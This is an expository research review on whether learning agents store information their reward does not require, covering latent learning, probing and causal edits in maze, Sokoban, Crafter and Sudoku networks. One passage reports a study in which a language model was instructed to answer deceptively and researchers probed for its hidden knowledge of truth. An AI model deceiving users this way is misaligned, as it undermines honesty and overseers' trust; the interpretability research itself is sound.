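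Adding distinctions without removing any can never lower the best possible score, as long as the extra distinctions use no resources. The case against surplus knowledge therefore depends on the resources it uses. Mark et al. (2010), who ran earlier evolutionary games on this question, point out that simplified perception can save time and energy. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) combines the harm from errors with the resources needed to process information, so organisms that need fewer resources for processing should evolve finer distinctions. But needing fewer resources would only weaken the pressure to forget distinctions that never reduce an error, and would give an organism no reason to acquire them.

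### Several goals, one set of senses

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, accept that selection acts only on fitness but dispute what follows. They describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog only had to choose where to lay its eggs, it could perceive very fresh and very salty water as the same. But it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water, so senses that didn't distinguish the two would lead it to the wrong pools for food.

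If salinity has four equally common levels, this becomes a version of the four-state world. Suppose eggs hatch at levels 2 and 3, and good larvae live at levels 1 and 2. The table shows how often the frog can correctly judge whether a pool suits each purpose.

| What the frog can distinguish | Eggs | Larvae |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 2 and 3 from levels 1 and 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Levels 1 and 2 from levels 3 and 4 | 50% | 100% |
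| Level 1, levels 2 and 3 together, and level 4 | 100% | 75% |
| All four levels | 100% | 100% |

Each goal alone requires one bit, but the two together require the frog to distinguish every salinity level. The frog then needs no new distinctions for any further goal that depends on salinity.

Berke and colleagues tested the general idea with simulated evolution. Agents chose among resources using an evolved perceptual system, and those that collected more had more offspring. As the number of independent goals increased, the difference between the most useful perceptual system and an accurate one disappeared. Berke and colleagues argue that averaging all the payoffs into a single function would not be enough, because an animal needs to know what a resource is worth for its present goal.

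The two groups differ mainly on whether the same perception has to serve several goals. The fitness-beats-truth theorem fixes the payoff function for one organism in one condition taking one kind of action. If the frog could change its senses whenever its goal changed, one bit would be enough for each goal. Berke and colleagues assume that it can't, since a stick doesn't look different to us when we want to burn it instead of fighting with it. Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem similarly assumes that the regulator has to store its observations before it learns its task.

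The same choice arises when training a network. An agent that learns its goal at the start of an episode can get by with storing just what that goal requires, while one that learns its goal at the junction has to store enough for every possible goal. Two experiments with the same set of goals could therefore produce very different representations if they reveal the goal at different times.

Neither side's argument implies that an agent needs to track the lamp. Berke and colleagues show that information useless for one goal can be necessary for another, but information about the lamp is useless for every goal. If agents keep it anyway, the cause must be how they learn or how their networks are built.

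### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

Experimenters could test these explanations in the corridor by varying the size of the network, the length of training and the number of tasks. Every agent would see 16 pictures and the lamp at the start, then lose sight of them. Each picture would have two versions, and each task would reward the agent for turning according to which version of one picture it had seen. Some agents would train on one task, others on four and others on all 16. They would find out which task they faced only at the junction. No task would involve the lamp.

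The networks could have 32, 256 or 2,048 hidden units. With ten runs for each combination of size and number of tasks, this makes 90 training runs. The experimenters would examine each network before training, when it first succeeds reliably, and after ten and a hundred times as much training. The possible explanations predict different results:

| What determines whether the lamp survives | Expected pattern |
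|---|---|
| Shortage of room | Small networks lose more lamp information than large ones, and lose more of it when they have more tasks |
| Continued correction of value errors | Lamp information goes on falling after the agent has mastered its tasks, even in large networks with one task |
| A general habit of remembering, learned from varied tasks | Lamp information rises with the number of tasks, at least in large networks |
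| The network's built-in memory | Lamp information stays close to its level before training |

The number of tasks is the most informative factor, because adding tasks should make agents less likely to remember the lamp if memory is limited, but more likely to if they develop a general habit of remembering. For agents with one task, 15 of the pictures are as useless as the lamp. If these agents remember those pictures but forget the lamp, the lamp may be harder to remember because its state changes.

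Evolving some of the networks instead of training them by Q-learning would separate the effect of reward from that of error correction. Once every agent in a population always turned correctly, selection would not favor agents that lost information about the lamp. If that information then fell as steadily as it does under Q-learning, correcting value errors couldn't be the main cause.

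## Whether incidental knowledge helps when the goal changes

Suppose the maze agent has learned to reach the exit, and the experimenter now rewards it for entering the red room instead. Knowing that east leads to the red room can now raise its reward, which it couldn't before. If the agent reliably goes east on its first attempt, it must have learned this fact before it was useful, and it must be able to act on it. Its earlier behaviour couldn't reveal this knowledge, because an agent without it would also have gone north to the exit. A change of goal is therefore the strongest behavioural test of whether an agent has learned structure that its original goal didn't require.

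Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten separate aims for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. One is to acquire reusable knowledge without relying on the reward that later makes it useful, and then to apply it efficiently in the same uninterrupted life. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent meets all ten, though some methods may meet individual aims.

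### Latent learning in rats

Psychologists call this kind of learning *latent learning*. Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea in 1929, and Edward Tolman developed it. In an experiment published in 1930, Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found food and went on making many errors. The third found no food until day 11, then found it every day.

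Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on these data, shows the late-fed rats' errors falling sharply on day 12, after a single rewarded run. Another Macmillan figure shows them already doing as well as the rats that had found food all along. Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats had formed a *cognitive map*, an internal picture of the maze, during the days without food.

The speed of the change suggests that the rats had learned something before day 11, but not necessarily a map. The food was at the end of the maze, so a rat could do well just by remembering which turns were dead ends. Both unfed groups had also improved somewhat, which suggests that something else, perhaps getting out of the maze, worked as a mild reward. Textbook accounts of latent learning also call for some caution. *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory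 psychology textbooks and found persistent errors in their accounts.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of experiment, which comes closer to a change of goal. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the researchers later put the rats back hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the food or water they needed. General eagerness can't explain this, because hungry and thirsty rats had to go to different places.

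### Three explanations of a gain

A trained agent may do better at a new goal than an untrained agent because it had already learned useful facts about the environment, because it learns faster once the new goal appears, or because it is better at moving and searching in any environment. An experiment needs a separate control for each explanation.

| Explanation | In the maze | Control that rules it out |
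|---|---|---|
| Earlier knowledge | The agent already knew where the red room was | Swap the two coloured rooms before the test. If the gain remains, knowledge of their positions didn't cause it |
| Faster new learning | The agent needs fewer attempts to find the red room and remember the way | Score only the first choice, before the agent has seen anything new |
| General skill | The agent explores efficiently and rarely gets stuck | Compare it with an agent that has had equal training in other mazes |

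Imagine that the trained agent chooses the correct corridor, the east one, on its first attempt in 90% of runs, while an agent trained in other mazes does so in 50%. After the experimenter swaps the rooms, the first agent still goes east in 90% of runs, so it is right in only 10%. Faster learning or general skill would not make an agent do worse than chance, but knowledge of the old layout would, because it is now out of date.

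An agent with recurrent memory can still learn when its network's weights are frozen. For example, it can discover the red room during an episode and go straight back to it. The agent's first choice after the goal changes is therefore safer evidence of earlier learning. A rat that heads for the water on its first thirsty run hasn't yet had a chance to learn from that reward.

The agent must also understand the new goal. As with the bets about the lamp, researchers can train it on similar cases, by having it follow the instruction "go to the red room" in other mazes but never in the test maze.

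### Objects that agents passed but never had to reach

Lampinen and colleagues used this remedy in a set of gridworld mazes. Each maze has 20 objects. During training, the agent has to navigate to 15 of them, while the other 5 are never its goal. These five differ from maze to maze, so the agent can learn what each instruction means in other mazes. It passes the five many times on its way to other objects. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 window around itself, so it can't look across the maze to find its target.

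The researchers trained agents in two ways. The reinforcement learning version used 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each, and some mazes came up far more often than others. The agent pursued five goals in a row in the same maze. It learned both from reward and from reconstructing what it currently saw and the instruction it had received. In the imitation version, a network learned without reward to predict the next step in records of optimal routes through 100 mazes of 25 rooms each.

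Both kinds of agent reached their training goals much more often than the objects they had only passed, even when they started from new positions. Lampinen and colleagues report the gridworld scores only in a chart, without exact numbers. The agents sometimes reached the untrained objects, but they could have found some of them by exploring. One would need to test the same agents in unfamiliar mazes to establish how many they found this way.

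Poor general skill can't easily explain the gap, since the same agents navigated well to other objects in the same mazes. The reinforcement learning agents also hadn't learned to ignore the untrained objects, because their second objective required them to reconstruct everything in view. But it didn't require them to remember an object once it was out of view. The result therefore fits the claim that reward selects only for what increases it, though these agents also learned from the second objective.

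### Bringing back old episodes

The researchers then gave agents access to relevant past episodes during both training and testing. They call this *oracle retrieval* because the agent didn't have to find the relevant episodes itself. The idea comes partly from neuroscience. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering particular events, impairs latent learning in some rat experiments but not others.

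Retrieval significantly increased success on the untrained objects in both versions, but scores stayed far below those for the training goals. In the imitation version, the retrieved routes passed through the same maze, included the target object and began at or near the agent's starting point, so an agent could do fairly well by following the old route until the object came into view. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent received saved memory states from earlier episodes, which were harder to use because the network had changed since it produced them.

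Reinforcement learning agents that had trained with only one goal per episode did well on training goals but failed on the untrained objects, even when they could retrieve past episodes. Reducing the number of mazes from 3,072 to 100 also led to poor results. Pursuing several goals in one maze gives an agent a reason to learn to use what it has just seen, and agents seem to need this skill before they can use a retrieved episode. These comparisons suggest that what an agent can do with its experience depends on its training conditions.

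### Information that is stored but not usable

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a network can store information in a form that works only for the task on which the network learned it. They write $f(x,t)$ for the correct output given an experience $x$ and a task $t$. In the maze, $x$ contains the agent's observations, $t$ might be "go to the blue pyramid", and $f(x,t)$ is the best next step. Training adjusts the weights to produce $f(x,t)$. The best step towards the red sphere, $f(x,t')$, may follow from the same observations, but the agent never has to produce it in that maze, so training never corrects errors in it.

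The clearest evidence comes from networks trained to predict text. In one experiment, each network learned 4,096 codebooks, which translated 40 input symbols into other symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an exercise that used it. The trained network passed two checks and failed the actual test:

- It could recite the definition, including the unused pairs, so it had stored them.
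- It could translate the unused symbols when the definition was in front of it, so it knew how to apply a definition.
- It could hardly ever translate those symbols without the definition in front of it.

A second experiment, on reversed facts, showed the same pattern. A network that learns "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" from memory. It can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in its input, but usually not from memory. Retrieval largely solved both problems. Retrieving irrelevant text didn't help with the reversals, and training on larger batches didn't help with either task, so the benefit didn't come simply from processing more text.

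The networks also had to learn how to use retrieved text. Without training examples that showed how to use information from earlier in the same text, their accuracy on the crucial test was only about 12% for reversals and 6% for codebooks, even with retrieval.

The gridworld experiment has no equivalent of reciting the definition, so its result is harder to interpret. The agents may have stored the positions of the untrained objects in a form they couldn't use, or they may never have stored them. Retrieval supplies the information again, so it can't distinguish these possibilities, but a probe for the positions could. The Reacher experiment showed that a separate planner can sometimes use information in an agent's Q-values for a new goal, but the gridworld agents had to use any stored information themselves.

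Networks can sometimes use stored information in new ways without retrieval. In a third set of text experiments, they answered reversed questions fairly well when related facts gave strong hints. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss earlier work on a language model that learned from separate documents that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a chain of associations was enough to produce these answers, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. A maze could offer similar hints. If an object the agent wasn't trained to find is beside a training goal, the agent can reach it by going to that goal, without knowing a separate route.

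### Unrewarded training in language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found latent learning in language models. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the rewarded version, a model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which measures how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

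$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the unrewarded phase, nobody checks the answers and every advantage is set to 1, so the weights still change, but training reinforces correct and incorrect answers equally. A rewarded phase on the same kind of problem follows.

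The unrewarded phase raised average scores on six sets of test problems by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Models that went through both phases finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of those trained with reward throughout. But the models practised mathematics in both phases, first without reward and then with it. Because the goal didn't change, the experiment doesn't test whether they had learned anything irrelevant to their original task.

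The small advantage of two-phase training is also uncertain. Each phase used the same settings, including 500 training steps, so the two-phase models may have had twice as much training. The researchers also report the best average score each model reached, which can favour lucky results. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did worse with two-phase training on three of the six test sets, but still finished 0.4 points ahead, largely because it solved two more problems in each of the two smallest sets.

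The "unrewarded" phase isn't quite neutral either, because it favours short answers, whether or not they are correct. The training formula divides the total push on each answer by the answer's length, $|o|$, so when every advantage is 1, the expected first update increases the average of $1/|o|$. If a model is equally likely to answer in 100 or 400 tokens (pieces of text), training makes the shorter answer more likely. This could account for some of the improvement, for example if longer answers tended to hit the length limit before they were complete.

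Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the unrewarded phase doesn't reduce expected performance. The proof assumes that the better a token is, the more the current model favours it relative to a reference model. If the reference is the model before training, as is usual, the two models are identical at the start. The theorem's formula then returns the model unchanged, so it doesn't explain where the first improvement comes from.

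### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rely on knowledge they had written down. MIT researchers gave a coding assistant running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island. The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and two landmarks, the Peak and the taller Spire. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there with no assigned task. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever they stopped, an automatic message told them to continue.

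Every hour, the system restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but kept the text files where the agent recorded events, facts and techniques. The model's weights never changed and the experiment had no reward, so reward-driven selection did not affect what the agents learned on the island. Earlier training may have shaped the model, but it was the same for every agent in the comparison.

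Cloos and colleagues then gave the experienced agents four goals, with an hour for each goal on a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with 13 new ones whose memory files contained only the initial instructions.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
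| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

Only the files differed between the groups, so the gains must come from them rather than from general skill in the underlying model. But the files could contain broadly useful advice as well as facts about the island. A comparison with agents that had spent 30 hours on a different island would help to separate the two. Learning during the test also contributed to the scores. One fresh agent discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks, and built five towers.

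Erasing particular notes gives more direct evidence that earlier knowledge helped. When the researchers removed every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files, its typical result fell from six towers to two, the number of five-block towers that the island's 12 starting blocks allow. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Another agent had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. The researchers ran each version five times but tested only three selected agents, so the results don't show how much of the whole group's gain came from such techniques.

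The knowledge was also not entirely incidental. Eight agents had already climbed the Spire as a project of their own, and the agents had practised building towers. Their memory instructions told them to record what would guide their future behaviour, whereas a network trained only on reward has no such instruction. The experiment shows that an agent can benefit from knowledge it gathered before anyone set it a task, but it doesn't show that training on reward would make an agent gather or keep such knowledge.

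Some of the notes were wrong, and these made agents worse at the new goals. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. Its towers became significantly taller after the researchers erased this belief. Another never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that lets an agent climb onto platforms. It didn't get onto a raised platform during its 30 hours on the island or in the tests that followed.

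## Whether agents use the structure that researchers find in them

Erasing one island agent's notes on its rock technique made the agent build fewer towers, so it must have been using them. The same test is harder to run on a trained network, because its knowledge isn't stored as sentences that an experimenter can find and delete. Researchers usually start with a probe, but a probe can decode a variable that the network never uses.

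Suppose that, in the version of the corridor where the panel and the lamp stay visible, the agent's network has three units. The signal $s$ is +1 for left and −1 for right. The first unit holds $s$, the second holds $3s$ and the third holds the state of the lamp, all copied from what the agent currently sees. The agent turns left whenever the first unit is positive. A probe on the third unit reads the state of the lamp perfectly, although that unit has no effect on the agent's actions.

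The signal is a less obvious case, because the agent does use it. Researchers often penalise large weights when they train a probe, and the smallest weights that recover the signal here are 0.1 on the first unit and 0.3 on the second. With these weights, nine tenths of the probe's output comes from the second unit, which the agent ignores.

| Unit set to zero, after a left signal | Output of the signal probe | What the agent does |
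|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Turns left |
| First | 0.9 | No longer follows the signal |
| Second | 0.1 | Turns left |
| Third | 1.0 | Turns left |

A probe trained on the raw observation would reveal the copying, since it would decode the lamp and the signal just as well, but it wouldn't show which unit the agent relies on.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) constructed a similar case with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave a planner a model whose internal state was the true state of the cart and pole, then added noise to the model's predictions. Probes read the state perfectly at every noise level, but the predictions and the reward got worse as the noise increased.

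Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested agents with built-in world models. Two kinds, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high reward even though their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers suggest that the agents' policy and value networks may compensate for the faulty model. So an agent's success doesn't show that it relies on accurate predictions, even when it has a component built for prediction.

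### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence that a model-free agent uses the structure that probes find in it comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes and four targets. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if the plans influence its actions.

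The agent's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. All three layers update three times before each move, in rounds called ticks, so the agent can keep computing while the board stays the same. Agents of this type solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move, as one would expect if they used the time to plan.

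Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Both have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These values depend on what the agent does later, so they aren't visible on the board, and the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended.

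The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question. Since "never" is correct for most squares, the researchers scored the probes with a measure that weights the five answers equally. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-observation probes a lot but hardly helped the others, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square.

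This comparison rules out a simple copy of the input, but not a network that computes a likely route by a fixed rule without considering alternatives. The researchers therefore also looked at how the plans formed. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

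The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is qualitative. In one level the researchers designed, the first decoded plan pushed a box down into a corridor and then along it to a target. That plan would have failed because the box would have blocked the agent's way to the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In other examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, much as in bidirectional search. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how often the agent rejects a bad plan before acting on it.

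### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each answer $k$. Adding this list to the agent's activity $g$ at square $(x,y)$ pushes the stored plan for that square towards answer $k$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally chooses the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in one set of levels and for a box in the other. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and added a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so merely confusing the agent was not enough. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size. Each figure in the table covers 200 levels and five separately trained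 or randomly generated probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often on the agent's path. In layer 3 they succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five random probes succeeded in roughly 70% of levels. These levels have just two routes, so almost any strong disturbance on the short one might send the agent along the other. The box edits in layer 3 are more convincing because the random edits almost never worked there.

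The edits also changed the decoded plan. A few steps after an edit, the probes showed a connected path along the long route, including squares that the researchers hadn't edited, so the agent had apparently worked out the rest of the new route itself.

The researchers also examined a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given time to wait. This is only a correlation, since both measures could improve simply because the agent was getting better at Sokoban, but it fits the results of the edits.

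### How the network builds a route

A plan could be a list of intended moves without any model behind it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the model in the weights of another agent with the same design. Each layer of the agent stores several numbers for each square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. They inspected the agent's 96 channels. In 59 of them, high activity on a square meant that the agent or a box would leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of several.

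The researchers then erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. When they did the same to the other 37 channels, it fell by 10.5%. Part of that gap could come from the larger number of channels, so they also did the same to a random 37 of the 59, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

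Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a chosen alternative action on its next move. Edits to the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, and edits to those for the agent's own movements succeeded 53.2% of the time. They attribute the lower figure to the test including moves where the agent was pushing a box, since the channels for its own movements matter only when it isn't. Edits to the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time in the best case, but they give little evidence about planning because those channels lead almost directly to the output.

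The weights between channels show how the agent extends a route. Suppose the "push right" channel is active at column 3, where a box stands. The push would move the box to column 4, so a plan to keep pushing right needs the channel to be active there too. One set of weights spreads the activity one square to the right. Another set works backward from a target, spreading the activity one square to the left, because a box that arrives from the left must have been pushed from that square. The weights between channels for different directions are weaker, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

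Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from growing through them. The same weights carry this negative activity back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The weights thus encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the network uses this fact to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model.

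Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers change what the agent could do. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger boards its routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the route-building weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. One level doesn't show how often this change works, but the researchers predicted the effect from how they thought the network worked. Most of their analysis concerns one network, though they found similar channels and weights in four others.

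All of this structure helps the agent earn reward. An agent that didn't represent where a push sends a box would fail many levels, so the Sokoban experiments support the claim that reward can produce planning. They don't show that agents also learn structure they don't need for earning reward. Testing that would require adding something like floor tiles that change colour whenever a box crosses them but don't affect the puzzle.

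The architecture also made this model unusually easy to learn. The memory is laid out like the board, and the weights connect neighbouring squares, so a single small pattern of weights can represent moving something one square. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

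### Features that a network can apparently do without

Two studies from September 2026, one of a network trained on solved puzzles and the other of a large language model, found much weaker links between the information that probes find in a network and the network's behavior. Neither network was a simple agent trained on reward.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles and 30 × 30 mazes by refining an answer over 16 rounds. It has two internal states, a high-level one that changes slowly and a low-level one that changes faster. After the last round, a probe on the high-level state predicted with 88.3% accuracy whether the digit in a cell repeated another in its row, up from 74.1% after the first round. In the mazes, a probe predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether the network's path was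 valid, but about 92% of the paths were valid, so always guessing "valid" would have been nearly as accurate.

The researchers then removed the direction that each probe had found. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the network's activity, the edit is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^\top \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Removing a single direction that the probes identified had little effect on the network's answers, about as much as removing a random direction. Replacing the entire high-level state with the state from another Sudoku puzzle cut accuracy by more than 60 percentage points and shifted the answer towards the other puzzle. So the network relies on the high-level state, but not on any single direction that the probes identified.

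The network may still use the information even if an edit meant to remove it doesn't change behaviour, because the activity for each cell has 512 dimensions and many of them may carry the same information. In the three-unit corridor agent, a researcher who removed only the second unit would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the agent didn't use the signal. Training a new probe after the edit would show whether the information was gone.

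Rodrigues and Kang also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They removed 50 features, converted the list back into activity and let the first network continue. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by about 3.4. In the mazes, the share of valid paths fell by 2.99 points with the most active features removed and 3.35 with random ones removed. They conclude that the network's computation is spread across its state.

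Another explanation is that both edits did the same damage because both passed the network's activity through an autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces activity imperfectly, so converting the activity to a list of features and back changes it even if nobody removes a feature. The researchers compared both edits with an untouched network, so their figures include this error. Removing the random sets may also have had little effect of its own. In one autoencoder with 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time, so 50 features drawn from the whole list would include only about six that were active more often. Passing the activity through the autoencoder without removing anything would show how much of the damage comes from the conversion.

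### A causal direction with misleading parts

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by subtracting the selected features from the original activity. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". A probe could decode from the model's activity whether a statement was actually true.

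The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
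|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 features chosen by both their alignment and their activity | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's entire direction | 18.1% |

The title overstates the result. Removing the probe's direction changed more answers than removing any of these sets of features, so the decoded direction did influence behaviour. The assumption that the features best aligned with the probe carry that influence was wrong. The alignment ranking ignores how active a feature is, and a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. As in the three-unit example, an edit's effect on the probe can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output more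 than three times as much as removing the 16 features high in both rankings, but it changed only half as many answers.

The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, which could bias the comparison towards those features. When they chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller. Shared features changed 12.2%, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranking favoured, and random features still changed 1%.

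The edits also did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The edit had mostly pushed the model towards answering "False", but an experimenter who counted only the changes might have thought it had stopped the deception.

These studies can't show how often reward-trained agents leave readable information unused, but the problems with the method apply to any network. The effect of an edit depends on whether the researcher removes a feature, a direction or a whole state, and removing one copy of some information can leave other copies in place. The Sokoban edits are a better test partly because they added information specifying a new route. Such an edit can work even if the old information survives elsewhere, and it lets researchers predict what the agent will do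 next, whereas after a removal they can often predict only that the agent will do worse.

### The Crafter agent's value function

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) claims that a model-free agent learned a world model of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls. It has no memory and sees only the area around it.

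The claim, from October 2026, concerns the agent's *value function*, a network that predicts the remaining reward from the current state. The researchers edited the observation, for example by deleting a tool, and checked whether the predicted value changed as expected from the rules of the game. They visualised the network's output by plotting its predictions over an episode and showing the edited scenes next to their predicted values.

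In the main test, they took 3,483 states in which the agent held an iron pickaxe and faced a diamond, just before it mined its first one. They removed the pickaxe, replaced all visible diamonds with stone, or did both. A diamond is valuable only to an agent with an iron pickaxe, so the original state should have the highest value of the four. It did in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Similar tests gave 87.7% for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and 99.3% for preferring a ripe plant to an unripe one, where chance is 50%.

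The network therefore does more than associate diamonds with reward. But it could pass the tests by learning that a diamond together with an iron pickaxe usually means a reward is close, without learning what the agent's actions do. This kind of value function doesn't take an action as input, so its output doesn't indicate which action mines the diamond. The tests also used states one step before success, so they don't show that the network could work out the value of a distant diamond.

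Other results suggest that the network relies on a shortcut. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs of early and late scenes, giving the agent the inventory from late in an episode lowered the predicted value in both scenes. The agent has no memory, but it can use its inventory to estimate which rewards it has already collected. This works well on average, but the predicted value usually falls when the agent acquires a pickaxe, even though the pickaxe makes new rewards reachable.

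The study doesn't test whether the agent uses any of this knowledge. Naderi and colleagues edited observations and measured predicted values, but they didn't edit the agent's internal activity or measure its actions. Training uses the value function to improve the policy, but the trained policy chooses actions without using the predicted values. The value function could therefore contain an excellent model that the trained agent doesn't use to make decisions.

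The study's closest evidence about behaviour is that the agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. This carried no penalty, whereas starving reduced its reward as its health fell. In 72% of these cases the predicted value just before was negative, which is consistent with ending the episode having become the better option. But the policy could have learned the habit directly from reward, so the match doesn't show that the prediction caused the action. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the habit disappeared, but this shows the effect of changing the reward, not of changing what the agent predicts.

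All the facts tested also affect reward, so even a convincing result would not be evidence about structure that agents don't use. The main results come from a single training run, and it's unclear how well they would hold in others.

### What an edit would have to show

To say that an agent uses a model, a researcher must predict how editing a variable in that model will change the agent's behaviour. The change must also be specific to that variable and larger than the change after control edits of the same size and location. A maze agent that has learned three goals (the exit, the red room and the blue room) shows how demanding this is. The red room is to the east and the blue room is to the west. Suppose a researcher finds what looks like the agent's record of where each room is, and swaps the two rooms in it.

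| Edit | Goal: red room | Goal: blue room | Goal: exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | East | West | North |
| Swap the rooms in a model that the agent uses | West | East | North |
| Change only a stored response to "red room" | West | West | North |
| Change a copy that the agent never consults | East | West | North |

If the researcher tested only the red room, the second and third rows would look the same. Testing the blue room distinguishes a model from a stored response, and testing the exit shows whether the edit affected unrelated choices. The pattern should appear in most runs, and random edits should rarely produce it.

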